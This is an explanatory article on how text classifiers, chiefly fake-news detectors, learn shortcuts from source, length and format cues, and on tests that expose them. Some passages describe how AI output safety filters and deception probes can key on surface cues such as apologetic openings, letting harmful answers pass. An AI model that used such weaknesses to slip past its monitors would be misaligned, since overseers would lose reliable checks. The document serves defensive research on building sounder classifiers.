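# Keeping text classifiers from relying on source, length and format cues

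## Source, length and format as shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set, such as spam or legitimate, reliable or unreliable, or harmful or harmless. News platforms, researchers and AI companies use classifiers when there is too much text for people to read. A classifier can get a high score without detecting what the label describes, because the publisher, length or layout of a text is often enough to predict the label.

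The ISOT corpus, widely used to train fake-news detectors, contains 21,417 genuine articles and 23,481 fake ones. All the genuine articles come from one newswire, Reuters, and the fake ones come from other sites that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Detectors trained on this corpus routinely exceed 98% accuracy, but a program could do that just by recognising Reuters articles. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, tested such detectors on political claims from an unrelated collection and found that they separated true from false hardly better than chance, though the claims were also much shorter than news articles.

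### How a classifier learns

The developer starts with labelled texts. Software splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. A simple classifier gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and compares the total with a threshold. Training adjusts the weights to minimize errors on the labelled examples. Larger models have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, but their training has the same aim.

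Many current classifiers start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues that training on the labelled examples. Training a probe takes less compute, because the developer leaves the language model unchanged, records its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and trains only a small classifier on them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that are close to probes, since they consist of a single trainable layer on top of a frozen language model. Probing began as a research tool. *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes a probe as a test of whether some part of a model holds information about a given property. Activations can hold information about a text's publisher as well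 as its meaning, so a probe can still rely on source cues even though it never receives the raw words.

To test a classifier, the developer holds back some labelled texts as a test set and trains the classifier on the rest. Developers usually split the texts at random, which catches a classifier that has merely memorised its examples. But a random split also puts articles from the same publishers in both sets.

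### Reading the scores

One of Verma's detectors classified 7,766 test articles, with "fake" as the positive class. It flagged 3,536 fake articles and missed 44. It passed 4,162 real articles and wrongly flagged 24.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts with the right label | 99.1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that really are positive | 99.3% |
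| Recall | Share of positive texts that the classifier flags | 98.8% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall); high only when both are high | 0.99 |
| False positive rate | Share of negative texts that the classifier wrongly flags | 0.57% |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| Average precision | Precision averaged down the list of texts, from highest score to lowest; a random order gives roughly the share of positives | 0.9995 |

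Accuracy misleads when positives are rare. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders whether each of 2,183 search results supported a Russian propaganda narrative. The coders judged that 18% did, so a program that always answered "no" would be 82% accurate. One of the paper's trained classifiers was 85% accurate but found only 44% of the results that supported a narrative.

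A small false positive rate can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the detector in the table kept its error rates on a stream of 100,000 articles, of which 100 were fake. It would catch about 99 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 570 real articles, so roughly six flags in seven would be mistakes. AUC and average precision measure how well a classifier ranks texts, but not whether the threshold in use is sensible.

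### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any property of a text that a classifier can use to predict the label. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) give the example of the name "Spielberg", which correlates with positive film reviews but expresses no praise. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about, so it fails when the data change.

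Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird pictures, where a water background is relevant to classifying the birds by habitat but not to classifying them by their bodies. Likewise, a Reuters dateline is a shortcut for a false-news detector but good evidence for a program that sorts articles by publisher.

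Verma's notation makes the difficulty easier to see. Write a document as *d* = (*s*, *c*), where *s* stands for the marks of its source, such as house style, formatting and editorial habits, and *c* for the content that bears on whether the article is true. Let *y* be the label. Standard training looks for the rule *f* with the smallest average error over the *n* training examples:

(1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*dᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

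Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the rule's answer departs from the label. The formula treats *s* and *c* the same way. If a rule that relies on content and a rule that relies on source marks both give the right answer on every training example, their totals are equal and nothing in the training favours the content rule. If content predicts the label less reliably than source does, the source rule has the lower total and the training favours it.

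To separate the two rules, a dataset would need texts in which *s* and *c* point to different labels, such as a false article from Reuters or an accurate one from a flagged site. Verma notes that ISOT has no pairs of articles from the same publisher that differ in truthfulness. A bigger model cannot make up for that, because the information is not in the data.

The shortcut is harmful when *s* predicts *y* much better in the collection than in the setting where the classifier will be used. If the relation always held everywhere, relying on it would not reduce accuracy.

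The division into *s* and *c* is an idealisation. Zhu and colleagues similarly split a text into a shortcut part and a task part, and they treat the task part as impossible to measure directly. In their experiments, they count the share of very common words such as "the" and "you" as a shortcut, but they concede that some of these words carry meaning and that the choice is debatable.

### How the correlations get in

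Much of the trouble in news classification starts with the labels. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) distinguishes three levels at which experts can judge misinformation: the single claim, the whole article and the publisher. Labelling publishers takes by far the least work because there are far fewer of them than articles. Dataset makers therefore often give every article its outlet's label, a form of distant supervision. For a contest on detecting extremely one-sided news, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, assembled 754,000 articles labelled by publisher and 1,273 that annotators had judged one at a time.

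Labelling articles by their site's rating gives some of them the wrong label. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report is sound and closely resembles the BBC's report from the same day, but it is labelled unreliable because of the Daily Mail's rating.

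How often an article's label differs from what its outlet would suggest depends on what the label is about. An outlet's politics affect most of what it prints, but a particular propaganda narrative can appear almost anywhere. In the political news collection from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020), only 3.11% of articles had a different political leaning from their outlet. Tonneau and colleagues tested a blocklist of known propaganda sites against their human labels, and it found 35% of the documents that supported propaganda narratives, with a precision of 43%. Of the supporting documents it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international-organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had rebounded on Europe.

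Even a low rate of wrong labels may matter a good deal, because the errors fall on balanced articles from partisan outlets and partisan articles from balanced ones. These are the texts from which a classifier could learn to tell *c* from *s*. Kiesel and colleagues suspect that this is why the large set proved so hard to use in their contest. The winning team found no way to benefit from it, and the system that came first on the publisher-labelled test came 27th on the hand-labelled one. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) considers outlet labels acceptable for training but not for testing, since they cannot give a fair assessment. They do seem clearly unsuitable for testing, but the contest gives some reason to doubt that they are acceptable for training.

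Even with correct labels, the problem remains if the true and false articles come from different sources, as in ISOT. Fact-checkers mostly examine suspicious stories, so a dataset built from their verdicts has too few true ones. Verhoeven and colleagues find that dataset makers commonly add true articles from a few mainstream publishers, and a classifier can then separate true from false by recognizing a handful of house styles. Some makers have instead produced false articles by editing true ones, which leaves the editors' style as a cue. Topic can also reveal the label. In FakeNewsNet, a collection built from fact-checking sites, Zhou and colleagues found that the words most indicative of unreliable news were mainly celebrity names.

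Length can also become a cue through the way a dataset is collected. In ISOT, the fake articles average 437 tokens and the real ones 396. This unintended difference is a weak cue for any single article, but it could be much larger in a collection that took one class from magazines and the other from news briefs. Longer texts also contain more of almost every word, so length indirectly affects a classifier that counts words unless the developer corrects for it.

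Stock phrases are often the easiest cue to spot. Besides datelines, Verhoeven and colleagues mention by-lines, attribution messages and requests for donations, each specific to one publisher. Some of these remained in their data after extensive cleaning.

Grunenwald and colleagues sort the underlying causes into three mechanisms:

- Selection bias: the way someone picks the examples creates a correlation. Taking all true articles from one newswire is an instance.
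- Confounding: a hidden third factor affects both the label and the cue. A publisher's commercial aims, for example, may shape both its accuracy and its style of headline.
- Label-generated features: the label itself produces the cue, as when a site prints a standard notice under its satirical pieces.

The distinction matters because better sampling can remove a correlation that sampling created, but some correlations exist in the world, and even a perfectly random sample would contain them. Collecting more data does not help much either. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and *UNMASK* (2026) cites earlier work in which annotation biases became more pronounced as datasets grew.

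### Three kinds of harm

Inflated test scores harm anyone who relies on them, even if the classifier is never used. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to detect unreliable news. Its accuracy was 96.94% when they split the articles randomly. When no site appeared in both the training and test sets, average accuracy fell to 80.36% and varied widely depending on which sites they held out. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a random split cannot reveal a shortcut because the test examples follow the same pattern as the training data, so a classifier that uses the shortcut passes as easily as one that uses the intended solution.

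If people believe the score and deploy the classifier, it fails on new sources. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. News classifiers have failed in the same way. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) describes one, trained on an early corpus labelled by outlet, that did well only on articles from the outlets in its training data.

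The failure is sometimes less severe. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a detector on news from 488 publishers, after masking text that identified the publisher. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) was 0.48 on familiar publishers and 0.37 on unfamiliar ones, a smaller drop than they had expected. On this evidence, publisher identity explains only part of a detector's performance. The researchers suggest that the variety of publishers helped, but that results on the more prolific publishers in the test set may hide worse results on the small ones.

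A detector can make unfair errors even when its average score is good and the sources are familiar. One that relies on source would suppress the Daily Mail's accurate report on Roy Moore and let through a false story in the style of a trusted newswire. Such errors harm writers whose texts happen to carry the wrong cue, who cannot avoid them by writing more accurately. Verhoeven and colleagues found worse results for publishers with fewer articles, and uneven results across political leanings. When they left right-leaning publishers out of the training data, the detector scored 0.19 on those publishers, compared with 0.56 on the kinds of publisher included in training. When they left out left-leaning publishers instead, the scores were 0.30 and 0.49.

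An output safety filter, a classifier that judges what an AI system writes, also learns from labelled examples and can pick up the same kinds of cue. Its source marks are traces of the dataset or AI model that a response came from. Suppose that most of the harmless responses in its training data are short refusals that open with an apology, and most of the harmful ones are long numbered instructions. The apology, length and numbering then predict the label, so the filter can reach a low error without assessing whether the instructions would help anyone do harm. Such a filter might pass a dangerous answer that begins with "I'm sorry" and block a long recipe for bread.

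## Which cue a classifier follows when several fit the labels

Researchers find out which of two cues a classifier follows by training it on texts where the cues always agree and testing it on texts where they conflict. Suppose all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, so the labels fit both "code or prose" and "Spanish or English". If the classifier then groups Spanish prose with the Spanish code, and English code with the English prose, it has learned to recognise the language.

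In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this experiment on RoBERTa. They paired four grammatical properties, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface properties, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or is in title case. Most of the models could learn each property on its own, but they often did not use the grammatical one when a surface property also fitted the labels. Versions pretrained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface property. Only the standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred grammar fairly regularly, and it still followed the surface property much of the time.

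The models relied on title case much more than grammar, but they showed little tendency to rely on sentence length. This is mildly reassuring about length cues, although a few extra words in a sentence are a much weaker signal than the difference in length between a news brief and a magazine feature.

### Rating the features

A 2026 study of feature strength repeated the experiment with 37 features, each a property that a text either has or lacks. They include language, capital letters, emotional tone, a planted word ("walnut"), lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim). Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could be combined in all four ways (both features, neither, or either one alone). The study trained on each of these 663 pairs in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests.

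Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, drawing on the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the intended features. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in three ways:

- Fine-tuning the whole model to answer "X" or "Y" after reading a passage.
- Training a probe on the activations averaged over the passage.
- Training a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

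The study measured each result in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to one answer over the other. The unit is the nat. For features A and B, the margin is the average log-odds in favour of A's answer over the two kinds of text that the training left out. The study found that one number per feature, its strength *s*, predicts the margin fairly well:

margin(A, B) ≈ *s*(A) − *s*(B)

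Chess ratings work the same way, with the expected result depending only on the difference between two players' ratings.

One test compared emotional tone with lying. The classifier had learned to separate emotional, false passages from flat, accurate ones, so either cue fit the labels. Given an emotional but accurate passage about the human skeleton, it chose the "emotional" label by 10.4 nats, or odds of about 33,000 to 1. Given a flat, entirely false passage claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, it chose "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1. These two margins average 8.0 nats in favour of tone. If the average across the whole test were the same, tone would be about 8 nats stronger than lying, and a feature 4 nats stronger than tone should beat lying by about 12.

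To test the formula, the study left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result.

| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of predicted to measured margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Stronger feature predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Consistent triples (if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C) | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Language and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. This is a problem for safety filters, because a classifier follows almost any accidental cue in the training data over the properties the filter should detect. Passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted which feature the classifier would follow little better than chance, so they probably do not explain the ranking.

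### Why probes follow the larger signal

For the averaged probe, a feature's strength is roughly a matter of how far it shifts the activations. Let *a* be the average shift that feature A causes, and *b* the shift that B causes. One training class has both features and the other has neither, so the class averages differ by *a* + *b*, and a simple probe scores texts along that direction. A text with A but not B lies ½(*a* − *b*) from the midpoint between the classes. Its score is therefore

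½(*a* − *b*) · (*a* + *b*) = ½(|*a*|² − |*b*|²)

A positive score means that the probe follows A, which happens whenever A shifts the activations further than B does, regardless of what the features mean. The derivation is approximate because the effects of two features do not add up exactly.

This account fits fine-tuned models less well, because they responded to planted words and other fixed marks much more than the marks' effect on the averaged activations would suggest. The study could not establish why, but suggests that a fine-tuned model can attend to a cue that appears in only one place.

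Deception probes trained on more realistic data seem to have the same weakness. *Position* (2026) tested existing probes on honest texts that shared surface features with deceptive ones, and the probes often flagged harmless sarcasm or recital as deceptive. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also notes that probes can score well on familiar data and fail elsewhere. Its method aims to keep only the activation directions that carry over to new datasets.

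### Telling the classifier what to look for

One easy remedy is to name the intended feature in the prompt, for example by asking the model to judge only how many specific figures a passage contains. With fine-tuning, this made the classifier rely more on the named feature in a large majority of cases, and usually even when it had previously favored another feature. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because its reliance on them had little room to increase.

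Naming hardly affected the averaged probe, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced every activation after it. The instruction changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the passage. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, also affected probes much less. It moved fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average and probes by 0.22, and the winning feature changed in only one of 663 probe contests.

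Scale helps fine-tuning somewhat. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, harmfulness by a lot and the others by less. Naming the feature also worked well at this size, even for lying, but probes again improved less. However, size and further training do not eliminate the problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the right answer. The paper attributes this to some feature of the prompt that had become associated with rebuttal in the training data.

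The more direct remedy is to add texts in which the cues disagree. Warstadt and colleagues needed only 10 such sentences in 10,000 to make the standard RoBERTa follow verb form over title case, while versions pretrained on 100 million or a billion words needed 100. The feature-strength study found that the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. In the same study, classifiers trained on three of the four combinations of the two features, with the third labelled by the weaker feature, handled the missing fourth correctly in 69% of pairs. They failed systematically once the gap in strength passed about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved safety behaviours such as lying.

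### How far to trust the ranking

A person designed the study's experiments, but AI agents carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The author is most worried about the generated passages, having only spot-checked them.

When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every text the same label. Reversing the pairing sometimes changed which feature the classifier learned. A model trained on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones learned confidence. With six correlated features instead of two, the ranking no longer carried over straightforwardly. This last result matters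 most in practice because real datasets usually contain many imperfect cues.

Still, the broad order is probably right. The probe ranking was almost identical in four other language models (rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99), and the fine-tuning ranking was similar (0.82 to 0.92). The exact strengths are less certain and are not a reliable way to predict what a particular filter will learn.

### What happens inside the model

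Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a single cue through GPT-2, an early language model. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained the model to classify sentiment. With the names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name used in negative training reviews replaced the original actor's. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the name used in positive ones. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified almost every review in which the name conflicted with the sentiment.

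The researchers looked for the cause among the model's attention heads, which copy information from one position in a text to another, and its MLP layers, which process each position separately. Their method, path patching, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a review containing the shortcut name.
2. Run it on the same review with a neutral name, and store the activations.
3. Run the first review again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one, and measure how far the balance between the two labels shifts.

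A large shift means the component helped the name determine the verdict. A few heads in the last layers, which the researchers call Label Heads, had by far the largest direct effect. A second round of patching showed that these heads depended mainly on MLP layers, especially the first. These MLP layers seem to add information about the actor at the position of the name.

In GPT-2, the activations at a word cannot depend on later words. So when a Label Head takes a verdict from the activations at the actor's name, it uses information formed before the model has processed the rest of the review, which the researchers call a premature decision. Transplanting this pathway into reviews with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews, so the pathway explains only part of that loss.

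Head-based Token Attribution uses the same idea to find shortcuts. It selects the heads that push strongly toward a label. For each token, it multiplies each selected head's attention to the token by how strongly the information copied from that token would push toward a label, then adds up the results. It separated shortcut names from neutral ones about as well as LIME, an established method that reruns the model on many altered copies of a text. It also left a wider gap between their scores and needs only one run. In ordinary reviews, it picked out ratings such as "4/10". But it can mislead when a model has processed the whole sentence properly, because the relevant information may have collected at the final full stop, and the method then attributes the label to the full stop.

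Switching off the Label Heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a conflicting name from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the heads caused much of the problem, at least for names in GPT-2. Switching off heads may not work as well for subtler cues. When the shortcut was rarer in training, more components were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to shortcut names and neutral ones. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

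### Whether generative classifiers avoid the problem

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they estimate P(*y* | *x*), the probability of label *y* given text *x*. A generative classifier instead estimates P(*x* | *y*), the probability of the text given each label, and picks the label with the highest joint probability, P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*). To build one from a language model, a developer puts the label in front of each training text and trains the model to predict the words that follow. Classifying a new text then takes one run of the model per label.

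Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers are less prone to relying on shortcuts. Once a discriminative model can label most examples correctly from a cue, it learns little more from those examples. A generative model still has to predict every word, so it keeps learning about the content too.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model that must account for the whole text also learns the cue, and then assigns a low probability to texts that break the pattern.

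Both teams used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and identity where the classifier is least accurate.

| Study | Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% |
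| | Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| | Predicts the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues, large models trained from scratch | Discriminative (BERT) | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| | Generative (GPT-2) | 90.0% | 36.7% |
| | Predicts the text, then the label (GPT-2) | 92.1% | 54.0% |

Some of the disagreement may come from how readily each classifier calls a comment toxic. Most comments are harmless, so a classifier that flags more comments can do better on toxic ones and worse overall, as in Li and colleagues' generative result. They chose their models by accuracy averaged equally over the two classes, whereas Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives the larger class more weight. The smallest generative model in the later study had a worst-group accuracy of zero, but its other scores match those of a program that always answers "not toxic", so its failure is weak evidence about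 shortcuts.

Kasa and colleagues' other experiments are harder to explain away. They rewrote film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones used Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones used mock-Shakespearean English, then tested the classifiers on reviews where this link no longer held. Worst-group accuracy was near zero for the generative GPT-2 and about 27% for the discriminative BERT. These two models differ in design and pretraining, but the discriminative approach also did better on artificial numerical data with networks of nearly equal size. Li and colleagues had found that generative classifiers did better on similar data with simpler methods, but this advantage disappeared when they made the genuine signal less reliable.

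The hybrid that predicts the text and then the label is no safer, since it helped in one study and made no difference in the other. Generative training may reduce reliance on a cue when the content predicts the label very consistently, but a developer cannot assume it will. Even the classifier with the best worst-group result in the table mislabels nearly four in ten comments in that group.

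## Cue-only baselines and held-out sources

No type of training reliably keeps a classifier from using shortcuts, so developers have to test for them. Three tests need only the dataset and a record of where each text came from. A developer can train a classifier on the suspected cue alone, train one to predict the source of each text, or keep some sources out of training and test on those.

### Training on the cue alone

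A cue-only baseline is a classifier that receives the suspected cue and none of the content. The method is well established in natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the procedure in four steps:

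1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples.

A cue-only baseline for a news detector might use only the outlet's name, the word count or the number of headings. If it scores much higher than a program that always gives the most common label, the cue predicts the label in this dataset, and a classifier could do as well as the baseline without using the content. Verma found that a single metadata field is enough to label every article in ISOT correctly.

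In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) ran several such baselines for detectors of AI-written Russian text. The corpus had 1,079 machine-written texts and 803 human-written ones, and each test held out a whole group, such as a genre or a source. A false positive here is a human-written text that the classifier labels machine-written.

| What the classifier received | Median AUC | Median false positive rate |
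|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | 1.00 | 100% |
| 22 style features | 0.997 | 3.8% |
| Four format features | 0.98 | 1.2% |
| Genre | 0.67 | 100% |
| Length | 0.44 | 63% |
| Shuffled labels (control) | 0.36 | not measured |

Four format features did almost as well as the full set of 22, so a high score on this corpus is weak evidence that a detector recognises how machines write.

The source baseline typically ranked all the machine texts above all the human ones, but it also classified every human text from an unfamiliar source as machine-written. This is probably because the model has no information about an unfamiliar source and defaults to the more common class in its training data, which was machine text. The human texts would then score above the threshold, and machine texts from familiar sources would score higher still. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not show these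 errors.

The control should have scored about 0.5, since shuffled labels leave nothing to learn. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes one way scores can fall below chance: removing test examples of one class leaves fewer of that class in the training data, so the model favours the wrong class. Keeping the class balance identical in every split corrects this. Whether or not this effect explains Kirichenko's control, it makes the length score of 0.44 hard to interpret. The safest comparison is with a shuffled-label run on the same split.

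A successful baseline does not prove that the full classifier uses the cue. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on natural language inference. It was 70% accurate with the hypothesis alone and 91% accurate with both the premise and the hypothesis. They then took examples that a simple baseline had labelled correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, where the hypothesis had a girl riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa did use the premise, though not consistently. It gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% when the right answer went from "neither" to "implies".

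A cue-only baseline that fails does not show that a dataset is free of cues. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together revealed the label, but neither did alone. A baseline given only one of the sentences cannot beat chance on such data, but a model given both can label every example correctly. Real data contain milder cases. Their classifier was 70.1% accurate with only the hypothesis and 74.6% accurate when the last noun of the premise was added, even though a single noun should be useless for the task. Similarly, length in news data might not predict the label overall but might predict it well within each outlet.

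Developers who do not know which cue to suspect can start with a classifier that only counts words. Zhou and colleagues found that one reached 86.9% on a dataset of Reddit posts, slightly above the published result for a much larger language model. When the results are that close, the larger model may be relying on simple word cues too, especially if the word counter's most heavily weighted words have nothing to do with reliability.

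### Naming the source

For this test, the developer replaces each text's label with its source, takes equal numbers of texts from each source and trains a classifier to predict the source. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trace the idea to a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros on image datasets.

Classifiers can recognise news agencies from very little text. McRae (2025), in *Southern Newswires*, trained three classifiers on American newspaper articles from 1960 to 1975, using only the headline, byline and first 100 characters. The F1 scores were 0.9925 for the Associated Press, 0.9999 for United Press International and 0.9876 for the Newspaper Enterprise Association. These scores probably overstate how distinctive the agencies' writing was, because a byline or dateline often names the agency.

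Mansour and Heckel compared C4 and FineWeb, two collections of web pages used to train language models. Although both come from the same web crawl and went through similar filtering, a small language model assigned 88% of passages to the right collection. Two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, a classifier trained on the remaining text still reached 72%, so formatting was a large part of the difference between the collections, but not all of it.

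High accuracy on this test shows that the texts contain enough information to identify their source, but a classifier trained for another task may not use that information. Some of it may be legitimate content, such as a financial newspaper's coverage of markets. The risk also depends on how well the source predicts the label. A developer can measure this without training a model, by giving every text the most common label of its source and counting how often that label is correct.

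Zhou and colleagues shuffled the reliability labels among news sites, so that a site's label was unrelated to its reliability, and trained RoBERTa on the result. On a random split it was still 95.0% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the true labels, so a model can get nearly the same accuracy just by recognising sites. They conclude that the model trained on the true labels did this too. That is plausible given how much accuracy fell on unfamiliar sites, but the shuffled-label result alone shows only that the model could have relied on recognising sites.

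### Holding out whole sources

In a source-disjoint split, no source appears in both the training and test sets. The developer assigns whole sources to training, validation or testing, then compares the classifier's results with those from a random split. The validation set (the texts used to choose between versions of a model) also needs its own sources. Otherwise the developer may pick the version that is best at recognising sources from the training set.

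Suppose a dataset has ten outlets with 1,000 articles each. At five of them, 90% of the articles are reliable, and at the other five, 90% are unreliable. A model that only recognises outlets can give each article its outlet's usual label and score about 90% on a random split. A model that classifies articles by their content and is right 80% of the time at every outlet looks worse on that split.

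A developer now tests both models on two new outlets, one of each kind, so that half the articles are reliable. The content model still scores 80%. If the outlet model gives every article the same label, it scores 50%. If it guesses one label for each outlet, it has a one-in-four chance of getting both outlets right and scoring 90%, an even chance of scoring 50%, and a one-in-four chance of scoring 10%. The average is 50%, but a single test could easily mislead the developer. Holding out many outlets, or repeating the split with different ones, makes this less likely. The cleanest test uses outlets with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles, because a model that gives all of an outlet's articles the same label then scores exactly 50%.

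### Why familiar data give no warning

On the random split, nothing about the outlet model's accuracy would worry a developer. Its confidence would not help either. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the *n* predictions into bins *B* by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

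ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

If the outlet model is 90% confident in every prediction and right 90% of the time on familiar outlets, its expected calibration error (ECE) on them is zero, the best possible score. If it stays as confident on new outlets but is right half the time, its ECE there is 0.4.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five language models fine-tuned on eight classification tasks. On AG News, a dataset for sorting news by topic, they attributed 92% to 97% of predictions to shortcuts, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01. One model classified a Reuters report on American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news.

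They also report, less convincingly, that better-calibrated models relied more on shortcuts. On hate-speech detection the share of shortcut predictions was about as high, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. Their definition of a shortcut is also broad, covering any prediction that depends heavily on words strongly associated with the label, such as "awesome" in a positive review. Their results do support the claim that a model can have a low ECE and still rely heavily on a few words.

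Based on medical images, Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training matches a model's confidence to how common the disease was among training images with the same cue, so the confidence is wrong wherever that frequency differs. When they adjusted a trained model's outputs as if the disease were equally common with and without the cue, its AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on the group where the shortcut had led to wrong predictions. The model had evidently learned something about the disease too, but the shortcut had dominated its predictions.

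### From satire to newspaper sections

In an early test of this kind in news classification, Stöckl (2018, *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning*) trained a simple word-based classifier to detect satire on about 60,000 German-language articles, after deleting publishers' marks, authors' names and some footers. On a random split, its accuracy was 99.6% and its F1 score 96.9%. To check whether it had learned to detect satire or to identify publishers, Stöckl trained the same kind of classifier to name the publisher, and it was right 98.4% of the time.

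Stöckl next held out two publishers, the newspaper *Kleine Zeitung* and the satirical site *Die Tagespresse*. Accuracy fell to 88.2% and F1 to 76.3%. The drop in accuracy understates the decline in performance, since labeling every article "not satire" would have scored 75% on this test. The published figures imply that the share of regular articles wrongly flagged as satire rose from about 0.1% to about 7%. One possible reason is that the remaining regular articles in the training data all came from two news agencies, so the classifier was not trained on any ordinary newspaper articles.

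Even the remaining success is hard to interpret. The test includes only one satire publisher, *Die Tagespresse*, and one news publisher, *Kleine Zeitung*, so a classifier could separate satire from news using any difference between the two publications.

*FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026) reports a more careful test on a different task, sorting French articles into seven newspaper sections such as politics, sport and the economy. The corpus has 87,637 articles from 13 outlets. A fine-tuned French language model correctly classified 86.0% of new articles from those outlets and 79.9% of 2,100 articles from four others.

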